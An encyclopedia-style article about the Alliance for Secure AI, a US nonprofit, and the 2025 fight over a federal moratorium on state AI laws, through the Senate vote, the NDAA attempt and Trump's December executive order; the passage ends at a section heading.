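# The Alliance for Secure AI's campaign against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

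## The organisation and the provision it opposed

The Alliance for Secure AI is a US nonprofit that warns the public about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In the summer of 2025 it campaigned against a federal moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans in Congress had put the measure into that year's main budget bill, which President Donald Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

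Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist from Texas, began work on the Alliance in 2024. The Verge's *Both sides of the aisle hate the AI moratorium* (2025), an interview with Steinhauser, dates its public launch to July 2025, but June is the better date, since The Texas Tribune had quoted him as chief executive by 27 June. The group is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, which may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. It works from Washington, though its first tax return has a San Francisco address. GuideStar, a database of US charities, lists it as Future Tech Insights Inc. It is separate from Alliance for the Future, which urged the Senate to keep the moratorium, and from the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition for open security tools whose launch SiliconANGLE covered in *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

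### Staff and politics

Steinhauser came to AI from conservative organising. From 2009 to 2012 he directed federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a group that helped build the Tea Party, the small-government protest movement of the Obama years. He was lead organiser of the Taxpayer March on Washington in September 2009, according to The Alliance for Secure AI's *Meet the Team*. He later ran Senator John Cornyn's 2014 re-election campaign and managed campaigns for Texas congressmen Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul. He sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, another group concerned with AI risk.

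The Alliance's staff have backgrounds on both sides of politics, although that record might suggest the organisation leans conservative. Of the ten people on its staff list, four have worked for Republicans or for Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organisation, four have worked for Democrats, and two have biographies that mention no party. Peyton Hornberger, the communications director, came from Young Americans for Liberty. Riki Parikh, the policy director, was counsel to one Democratic senator, Michael Bennet, and press secretary to another, Mark Warner, before advising the Secretary of Homeland Security. He has also worked for Meta and LinkedIn. The creative director previously ran digital communications for the Republican Speaker of the House, and the senior policy manager worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

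The Verge also calls the group bipartisan, and The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) presented it as an attempt to unite left and right behind AI regulation, with separate advertisements for each side. It is fairer to call the group bipartisan with a Republican chief executive. Steinhauser's party matters because the moratorium's sponsors were Republicans and he had spent some twenty years advising people like them.

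The Alliance for Secure AI's *Our Priorities* groups what the Alliance wants from government under four headings. The Alliance asks for baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release, and for liability rules that hold companies responsible for foreseeable harm. It also wants openness about AI's effects on jobs, policies that account for the energy and resources data centres use, and tighter control over exports of advanced chips to US adversaries. None of the four headings concerns state powers as such, and the group later asked Congress for a national minimum standard that states could exceed. In 2025, though, Congress was not offering such a standard, and states were writing most AI rules.

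### Money

The Alliance's funders are not public. Its first tax return, available on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, covers 20 August to 31 December 2024. The group received $100,000 in contributions and spent $4,143, all of it on outside contractors. The public copy omits the source of the contributions, as US law allows for charities of this kind. The group described its work in those months as planning for 2025, setting up operations and starting research on hiring a team, and it reported no lobbying. The return lists five unpaid officers and directors: Jason Schukraft as president and treasurer, Molly Kovite as secretary, Page Hedley and Mike Levine as directors, and Steinhauser as chief executive.

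By the end of June 2025 the Alliance was paying for a six-figure advertising run, and it later built a staff of ten. The $95,858 it had left at the end of 2024 would not have covered both for long, so it must have received other money in 2025. The 2024 accounts do not show how much it received or from whom.

The technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI-safety groups, has documented hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Weiss-Blatt argues that much of their money ultimately comes from a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. Fortune (2025) reported the argument, along with Weiss-Blatt's estimate that these donors have spent more than $1 billion on the existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt identified Open Philanthropy, the funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin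 Moskovitz, as by far the largest. Open Philanthropy rejected the suggestion that it was spreading science-fiction doom. The argument concerns the whole field and does not establish who funds the Alliance. But the Alliance keeps its donors private, which makes the argument hard for it to rebut, and it is reasonable to ask who funds an organisation that criticises the political spending of AI companies.

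### From a ban to a funding condition

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025 as a direct federal preemption of state law. Its operative sentence, which the association NAIA quoted in a letter to members of Congress, would have barred every state and local government from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) quotes a definition that included any computational process, even ordinary statistical modelling, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. Under that wording, the ban could have covered a state rule about a fairly simple hiring or credit score.

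Supporters wanted to prevent what they called a patchwork of differing state laws that a company would have to obey at once. In its 28 May letter to Senate leaders, Alliance for the Future (2025) counted more than a thousand AI bills pending in the states. It described the House text as a pause on new AI-specific laws that left general consumer-protection and civil-rights law in force. Keeping those general laws in force was an important limit on what the states stood to lose. But "a pause on new laws" is too mild a description, because the text barred states from enforcing "any" AI law, including those already on the books.

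Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea. Steinhauser, who has discussed it with Cruz, told The Verge that the senator is motivated by a sincere belief that the United States must beat China to advanced AI and by a dislike of burdensome regulation. Steinhauser also thought that investors and White House advisers close to the industry had too much influence on the question.

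Cruz could not simply copy the House text. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets a bill on taxes and spending pass by simple majority, but the bill must comply with the Byrd rule. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, explained that this rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose effect on it is merely incidental to their main purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what qualifies. The committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) included $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its technology with AI, but the ban on state laws was separate from that funding and did not depend on anyone accepting it.

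So Cruz tied the moratorium to federal funding. The version his committee released on 5 June dropped the outright ban and added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion that pays states to extend broadband. Roll Call (2025) reported that a state would have to pause its AI regulation to be eligible. On paper, a state could choose to keep enforcing its AI laws and forgo the money. Because federal spending depended on that choice, the provision had a budgetary effect to show the parliamentarian.

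After the redrafting, the parliamentarian ruled on 21 June that the provision could stay in the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication. Axios (2025) reported that parts of the section now had official cost estimates showing a small budgetary impact, and that $25 million set aside for AI infrastructure service agreements had helped the provision pass the parliamentarian's review. Opponents regarded the redrafting as a device to keep the provision in the bill, because its effect on the budget was slight compared with its effect on state law.

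### The $42 billion question

Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money a state would put at risk by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said it was only a share of the new $500 million, while Cantwell said it was all of the state's BEAD funding.

Cruz's first description had been closer to Cantwell's. Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz bill* quotes a summary in which Cruz's office said the bill "forbids states collecting BEAD money from strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". That wording covers every state in the program. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that by 25 June, when the committee released a revised text, Cruz was calling the measure voluntary and a "temporary pause", and denying that it affected existing broadband money.

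The disagreement was over the word "obligated". An agency obligates money when it legally commits the money to a recipient. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of BEAD, had already committed the original $42.45 billion to the states. The moratorium applied only to funds obligated after the bill became law, so supporters concluded that the original money was safe.

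Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, read another clause as allowing NTIA to deobligate the existing money, or withdraw its commitment. Once the agency committed the same dollars again, they would count as newly obligated and the AI condition would apply to them. NTIA could therefore use $500 million, 1.2 per cent of the fund, to put conditions on all of it.

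Tech Policy Press set out both readings and added a point about the drafting that seems hard to answer: if Cruz had meant to cover only the new money, he could have cross-referenced the paragraph appropriating it.

The condition applied to "amounts made available to carry out this section", which covers all of BEAD. The text therefore permitted what Cantwell feared, though NTIA might not have done it. Democratic committee staff pointed out to Axios that Arielle Roth, the nominee to run the agency, was a former Cruz aide.

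The parliamentarian seems to have had doubts too. Cantwell told Politico, in a report reprinted in Mostly Medicaid's *Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill health care plans*, that the parliamentarian had asked Cruz to rewrite the language so that it clearly did not affect the $42 billion. Cruz's spokeswoman would not discuss private consultations. The two senators still disagreed on 30 June, the day before the vote. Because the provision was removed, no agency or court had to settle the question.

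### What Texas stood to lose

Cruz's own state, Texas, had just passed an AI law. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill in late 2024 that would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems much as the European Union does. In March 2025 he replaced it with a far narrower version focused on how government agencies build and use AI, according to Brookings. Governor Greg Abbott signed the result, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in June, to take effect in 2026. The act also forbids anyone to develop AI with the intent of encouraging self-harm or crime, discriminating unlawfully or producing child sexual abuse material. It leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

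Under the House ban, the AI-specific parts of that act would have been suspended before they took effect, and Texas could not have enforced them until 2035. On Cruz's reading of his own version, Texas could have kept the act by giving up its share of the $500 million. An even split among the fifty states, used here only to show the scale, would make that share $10 million. On Cantwell's reading, keeping the act would also have endangered the state's broadband grant, which would be about $850 million if the $42.45 billion were split the same way. A legislature might well give up $10 million to keep a law it had just passed, but $850 million would be much harder to give up, and a state would have had to decide without knowing which reading was correct.

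The moratorium posed a greater problem for Texas because its legislature meets in regular session only every other year. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who wanted Texas to regulate lightly, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo protections for children that the state had just passed, two years before lawmakers could return to the subject. The Texas Tribune reported that Senator Cornyn, Steinhauser's former client, was also "concerned" about what would happen to the Texas law, though he doubted that Congress could write federal rules that kept up with the technology.

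Steinhauser told the same newspaper that states have a "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens, and that they serve as laboratories where lawmakers can try out statutes before Congress builds on them. The tech-aligned American Edge Project replied that a state-by-state system would slow the country down in a race with China. Both sides could claim to want national rules eventually, but they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. Under the moratorium, Texas would have had a finished law that it could not test without penalty.

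## The June 2025 advertising campaign and the Senate vote

On Monday 30 June 2025 the Alliance began a six-figure advertising campaign aimed at the Washington area. Senators spent that day and night voting on amendments to the budget bill, and at about four in the morning on 1 July, less than a day after the advertisements began running, they removed the moratorium from the bill.

### The two advertisements

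The Alliance made one spot for conservatives and one for liberals. The conservative spot ran on Fox News and Newsmax. According to The Hill, it used a clip from Ted Cruz's podcast in which Cruz asks Elon Musk for the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity" and Musk answers, "Likely 20 percent." Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide who hosts the *War Room* show, then warns that productivity gains for technology companies mean eliminating human workers. In the spot for MSNBC and CNN, the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein calls AI the most disruptive thing ever to hit labour markets. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont then tells people that the job they have today will be gone in 10 or 15 years.

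None of these clips mentions the moratorium or state law. The Texas Tribune, which had reported the plan three days earlier, described a campaign to remind conservatives that their own politicians, Cruz among them, had once expressed alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue". The advertising therefore seems to have been a general warning about AI, though a caption or closing line could have brought up the bill. The clips alone would have pointed to the vote only for viewers following the Senate, who could see the moratorium's sponsor, Cruz, worrying about the technology he wanted states to leave alone.

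As a charity, the Alliance could publicly oppose a pending bill if it kept its lobbying within the legal limits. Under the Treasury regulations for charities that opt into a fixed spending test, a message to the general public is "grassroots lobbying" if it refers to specific legislation, expresses a view on it and urges people to act, for instance by calling a senator. A stricter rule covers paid mass-media advertising in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill. Such an advertisement is presumed to be lobbying if it expresses a view on the bill's general subject and either mentions the bill or urges the public to contact legislators about the subject. An advertisement that only warns about AI meets neither definition, even just before a vote.

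The classification matters for a six-figure campaign. A charity that opts in to the regulations' sliding scale has to spend about $5 million a year on its charitable work before it can spend $100,000 on grassroots lobbying. Charities that have not opted in face a vaguer rule that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do. The Alliance could have named the moratorium in its advertising, but it would have had to keep the cost within one of these limits.

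### Laboratories and the patchwork

Steinhauser had told the Tribune that he opposed the moratorium because states have a duty to protect their citizens and serve as laboratories for federal law. He gave an example of the need for protection in GovTech's *Senate Drops AI Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill*. If an AI weapon caused a big cyberattack or a physical attack, he said, local officials and emergency workers would be on the front lines, and they would need tools to defend against it and a say in what limits to put on advanced AI. Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator, had made much the same argument in a letter to Cruz and Cornyn the day before the vote. The argument is a good reason to let states prepare for attacks, but a weaker reason for them to regulate the companies that build the models, because a state can train and equip its emergency services without any law regulating AI.

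The argument that states serve as laboratories is stronger. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so states can try different ones, and Congress can copy the successes and avoid the failures. Texas had already done some of this when its legislature dropped a European-style bill for a narrower one. But such experiments need enforcement, which the moratorium would have penalised.

Supporters of the moratorium emphasized the burden that differing state laws would place on companies. A developer usually sells one product across the country, and complying with fifty sets of definitions, audits and disclosures would require lawyers and engineering time that a startup may not have. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, said in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* that a patchwork would "strangle innovation & crush startups". StateScoop quoted Daniel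 Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, who contrasted the prospect of conflicting state rules with China's coordinated national strategy. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) to the speed of state legislation and the quality of the bills.

These costs are real, though supporters sometimes overstated them. The R Street Institute, the right-leaning think tank that had proposed a moratorium in 2024, wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. AEI gave the same figure as the number of *bills* that state legislators had proposed that year, and added that some of the worst had already failed. The argument about China also depends on which state laws are involved. Conflicting rules on how to test advanced models might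 well slow a developer down, but a law against cloning a singer's voice would hardly delay the training of a new model.

The Senate version also might not have ended the patchwork of state AI laws. If only the new $500 million was at stake, as Cruz maintained, states with AI laws could decline their share and keep enforcing them, so the patchwork would have survived in the states that had done most to create it. If all $42 billion was at stake, as Cantwell feared, the measure might have brought state laws close to uniformity, but only by threatening rural broadband. Supporters who assured states that their broadband money was safe were therefore also conceding that the measure might not achieve its purpose.

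The moratorium contained no national rules to replace the state ones. The trade association TechNet argued that a pause would give Congress time to write them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI risk, told the Tribune that when Washington does nothing and states are barred from acting, the country has in effect decided to "prioritize innovation over everything else". Congress's record gave some support to each side. Cruz had steered a bill through Congress against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Trump had signed it in May. But after years of trying, Congress had still not passed a general online privacy law, and companies had operated under differing state privacy laws in the meantime.

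O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, agreed with the moratorium's supporters that a patchwork of state laws is a problem, but rejected the moratorium as a solution. That seems right for this measure. The case for letting states experiment would be weaker against a federal law that replaced their experiments with protections of its own.

### The five-year compromise

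By the last week of June, four Republican senators openly opposed the provision: Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked congressional leaders to drop it. Blackburn wanted to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law passed in March 2024 that protects performers against AI imitations of their voices, as well as state laws on children's safety online.

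On Sunday 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new text. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and rights of publicity, which let people control the use of their name, image and voice. PYMNTS quoted Blackburn as saying she was "pleased" with the change. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cited a Politico report that she expected Cruz to help advance her Kids Online Safety Act in return for her agreement.

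A listed law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Late that same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the legal research group LawAI, published an analysis of that phrase, *The AI Moratorium*. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act targets AI almost exclusively, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court could easily call that burden disproportionate, and the law that Blackburn most wanted to protect would then lose its exemption.

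Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to the last item in the list, common law, a reading that could have saved the exemption. A comma separated the condition from the whole list, and common law, which judges develop case by case, is general and would rarely single out AI anyway. They also noted that the earlier draft had exempted "generally applicable" laws without any such test. Some laws on facial recognition or data protection that were safe under the ten-year version might therefore have been at risk under the five-year one, and companies could probably have sued to find out whether they were.

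R Street Institute disagreed, saying the new language only clarified existing exemptions and predicting that states would stretch them to regulate AI under another name. That could have happened in some states, but the prediction does not explain how a law specifically about AI would pass a test of disproportionate burden. Arnold and Bullock's reading fits the text better. Even if R Street had been right, courts would have had to settle the question state by state. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that the lawsuits might produce a new patchwork.

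### How the deal collapsed

On Monday morning both sides thought the moratorium would pass. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a reconstruction for The Verge, that Mike Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. Davis, a conservative lawyer with good White House contacts, asked to take over the first hour of *War Room* to attack the compromise, which he called "worse than the original". Afterwards Bannon spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she withdrew. Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it.

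Meanwhile, advocacy groups were sending LawAI's analysis to the Senate leadership. More than 130 organisations, led by Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), signed a coalition letter that day making the same legal objection, that many of the supposedly exempt laws burden AI by design. Cantwell's staff quoted the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, along with statements from twelve individual organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a dockworkers' union.

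At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that Blackburn no longer backed the compromise. She confirmed it two hours later, calling the provision "not acceptable", and at nine she filed an amendment to remove it, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then joined them. Supporters still hoped for help from Trump, who, according to Cruz, had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Republican lobbyists heard that Trump would issue a statement at one in the morning, but he never did. At around four the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against.

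The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The House agreed to the Senate's text 218–214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

The Senate was much more evenly divided on the moratorium than the final count suggests. All 47 Democrats were likely to vote for removal. Among Republicans, Hawley and Paul brought the number to 49, Blackburn to 50, and Collins to 51, a majority. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* lists the same four Republicans as on record against the proposal on Monday night. There was perhaps one vote to spare, if Johnson still held to his earlier opposition. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from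 big beautiful bill* (2025) fairly describes the Republican opposition as a small rebellion.

Once the rebels had a majority, the provision was going to lose, and the other Republicans had little reason to defend it. Their own governors disliked it, and Trump had not asked them to support it. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He had an interest in saying so, but Nguyen and Transformer also report that the moratorium looked safe until Blackburn changed her mind. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who still favoured a moratorium, told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable" and that he wanted two Senate committees to negotiate a long-term solution with industry.

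Nguyen argues that the 52 Republican votes for removal show the populists' power over the party. This is partly right, since senators plainly did not want a recorded vote against Bannon's audience. But the result was already certain, so the votes are little evidence of what those senators would have done if the outcome had depended on them, or if Trump had spoken at one in the morning.

### Competing claims of credit

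Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, agreed that events went roughly as the two men described. After publication, a spokeswoman for Blackburn disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal.

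Transformer gives more of the credit to Encode, ARI, LawAI and the coalition they helped build. It points out that Blackburn accepted the moratorium when she believed it spared laws protecting children and creators, and abandoned it when she learned that it probably did not. Her complaint that the language was unacceptable "to those who need these protections the most" fits this account. The two explanations are compatible, since LawAI's analysis could have given Blackburn a reason to withdraw while Bannon offered her political cover. The public evidence does not show which mattered more.

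The campaigning groups published figures for their own work. MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, said the group had helped to gather more than 25,000 petitions and to organise coalitions of over 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators. It had also held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers the Thursday before the vote. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, said that its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", a description broader than the moratorium. These figures cannot be added together, because several organisations shared the work on the legislators' letter, as *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* shows, and many groups signed more than one letter.

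The Alliance has nothing comparable on record for this fight. It did not sign the 30 June letter, or the similar one that Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance sent on 27 June. Two earlier letters were sent before the Alliance was public. More than 140 groups signed the one in Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025), dated 19 May, and Common Sense Media (2025) announced the other, from 77 groups, two days later. Demand Progress sent another letter, to the Senate, in June. Its *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* names only a few of the signatories, including Mozilla and Public Citizen but not the Alliance. As a new organisation, the Alliance may have had practical reasons for not signing such letters, and it did sign a coalition letter against preemption in November.

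State law was also not yet central to what the group asked for. Its July open letter to Trump, Vance and Congress, which appears in the Alliance for Secure AI's *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now*, called for chip export controls, whistleblower protection and funding for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The letter said the best way forward was for AI companies to set standards voluntarily, with oversight from the center. It did not mention the moratorium or the states.

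The evidence shows at most that the Alliance played a small part in a large opposition. Steinhauser gave Texas reporters a conservative's case against Cruz's provision, and he may have had some effect in private conversations. It is harder to credit the advertisements with any influence. Bannon appeared in one of them on the day he was fighting the compromise, but his influence that day came from his own programme and his calls to Blackburn. Transformer's account of the victory mentions the Alliance only in a separate item about its publicity. The advertisements, which began that same Monday, were about killer robots and jobs, not Blackburn's objections about children and musicians.

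## The defence bill and the executive order of late 2025

The Senate vote in July removed the moratorium without settling whether federal law should preempt state AI law. Cruz returned to AI policy about ten weeks later with the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let developers apply for waivers from federal rules while they tested products, as Hendrix and Lennett (2025) explained in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. Steinhauser complained in Common Dreams' *Advocates Warn Against Ted Cruz's Industry-Friendly 'Sandbox' for AI* that the bill "removes much-needed oversight", and he asked who would get into the sandbox and why. Companies with waivers would still have to obey state law, so the waivers would not preempt it, but Cruz's wider framework also proposed to counter "burdensome" state regulation.

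### The attempt to use the defence bill

In November, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill. Members of Congress often add unrelated measures to it because it nearly always passes. According to StateScoop, House majority leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News on 17 November that leaders were offering colleagues language for a new ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump backed the idea the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He asked for a single federal standard, in the defence bill or a separate one.

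The public never learned what the ban would have covered. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, MacKenzie pointed out that neither chamber had put preemption in the version of the bill it passed, and that Scalise had released no text or summary.

Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Some Democrats were open to a deal. The Punchbowl report, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025) reproduced, described moderates and members of the California delegation who wanted a federal AI law that preempted the states. But they would not accept a blanket pause on state regulation without a federal standard first, and Scalise had not publicly presented one.

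### The coalition letter of 19 November

This time the Alliance signed a joint letter, sent on 19 November to the leaders of both parties and of the armed services committees. Demand Progress brought together the more than 250 organisations behind it, according to its release *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).

Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) mainly argued that Congress had passed no comprehensive protections of its own, so a ban on state laws would leave people with none. The signatories wrote that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". They listed harms that states were already trying to prevent, including sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, biased healthcare decisions and pornographic deepfakes. They also mentioned cyberattacks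 on infrastructure and biological weapons, which are closer to the Alliance's own concerns.

The claim about accountability was too strong, because nobody had published the measure's text. Supporters of the summer moratorium had said that general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would stay in force, and the new version might have kept those laws too. The signatories' second argument holds even if it did. Regulators need to know how an AI system works before they can show that it broke an ordinary law on negligence or discrimination. If Congress blocked the state rules that make companies disclose this, the general laws would be much harder to enforce.

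The list of signatories leans heavily to the left. It includes unions such as the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law signed, as did consumer groups such as Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. Child-safety groups that signed included Common Sense Media, Fairplay and several parents' organisations. Tech-accountability groups included the Tech Oversight Project, Encode and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Greenpeace USA and the Green Party of Ohio also signed.

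Signing alongside progressives was unusual for a group led by a former Tea Party organiser. The signature shows that the Alliance was now willing to defend state AI laws in public beside them, which it had not done in its July open letter. It does not show that the Alliance shared their wider politics or shaped the letter. The Alliance was not among the five signatories singled out in Demand Progress's press release.

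Signing the letter carried some political risk. It defended state laws aimed at "algorithmic discrimination", and three weeks later Trump condemned one such law, in Colorado, as a source of ideological bias. When Steinhauser told The Verge in December why red states were opposed, he talked about children, religion and the Constitution, and did not mention discrimination.

The Alliance does not appear to have joined a comparable conservative letter. The best-known conservative critics of preemption, such as the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, are not on the 19 November list. Faith leaders sent their own letter on 24 November, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published. More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Congress the same day (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*).

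Free-market conservatives were organising for the other side. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026) led a coalition letter asking Congress for a national approach. Its signatories included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and a fellow of Alliance for the Future. Steinhauser had made his career among small-government activists like these, but on AI he had more in common with social conservatives.

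### Sixteen Texas senators

Steinhauser's best evidence of support on the right came from Texas. In November, Angela Paxton led a group of 16 state senators, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, who wrote to Cruz and Cornyn. They warned that under a moratorium, the state's work on child pornography, data privacy, discrimination and holding large technology companies accountable would be "rendered moot", The Texas Tribune reported. They asked the two senators to support the Texas law and oppose any federal attempt to restrict state regulation.

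Steinhauser told The Verge that the letter proved "very far-right Republicans" and "far-left Democrats" in the legislature could agree. He said that its organisers had collected the names at short notice and that more senators would have signed. The 16 signatories were already a bare majority of the 31-seat Texas Senate. The Tribune credits the letter to Paxton, who had written a similar one in June. Nothing in either account suggests that the Alliance organised it.

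On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and that leaders were looking at other options, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Democrats, several Republican lawmakers and some governors had strongly opposed the measure. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited its removal to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, and did not name the Alliance. Scalise's remark does not show how much the letters mattered, since the need for Democratic votes could have stopped the measure even if no letters had been sent.

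### What the executive order could do

The White House had also drafted an executive order. The draft leaked on 20 November, and the administration apparently held it back while Congress tried to act through the defence bill, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), divides its tasks among several parts of the government.

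| Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Secretary | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) | Bar states with those laws from leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
| All agencies with discretionary grants | Consider requiring states not to pass or enforce conflicting AI laws | None |
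| Federal Communications Commission | Begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state ones | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception preempts state AI laws | 90 days |
| White House advisers on AI and science | Draft a preemption law for Congress | None |

None of these steps cancels a state law when the president signs the order, because an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. Under the Constitution, federal law can override state law, but only if it comes from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid, for example because it unlawfully regulates commerce between states. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) advised businesses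 to keep obeying state laws in the meantime.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which supports preemption, also placed the final responsibility for a national framework on Congress in *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025). Carol Alvarado, who leads the Democrats in the Texas Senate, told the Tribune that only Congress could preempt state law. EPIC has since contested every federal preemption move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

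The Federal Trade Commission's task depends on a rather strained argument. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The administration argues that a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is ordering it to deceive people, so federal law should override the state law. Trump's example was the Colorado law, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A court would first have to agree that the state law requires false answers, and a policy statement from the commission would not settle that.

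The threat to funding could work faster, because a state might change its plans before any court ruled. The order applies to "non-deployment funds", the BEAD money left after states have paid to build broadband connections. Broadband Breakfast put this at $21 billion across the states and territories, about half of the original fund. The program had set aside up to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to the Tribune, though the order threatens only the part the state does not need for construction. Texas's AI law was due to take effect on 1 January, before the Commerce Department had to say which laws it considered onerous.

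The Tribune described the order as making an exception for child safety, and was unsure how officials would enforce it, but the exception appears only in the instructions for the draft law. That law must not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce evaluation and funding contain no such limit, so the administration could leave child-safety laws alone but does not have to. Paxton feared that legislatures would hesitate to pass AI laws whatever the exceptions, and the order's wording gives them some reason to hesitate.

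### Steinhauser's case to Republicans

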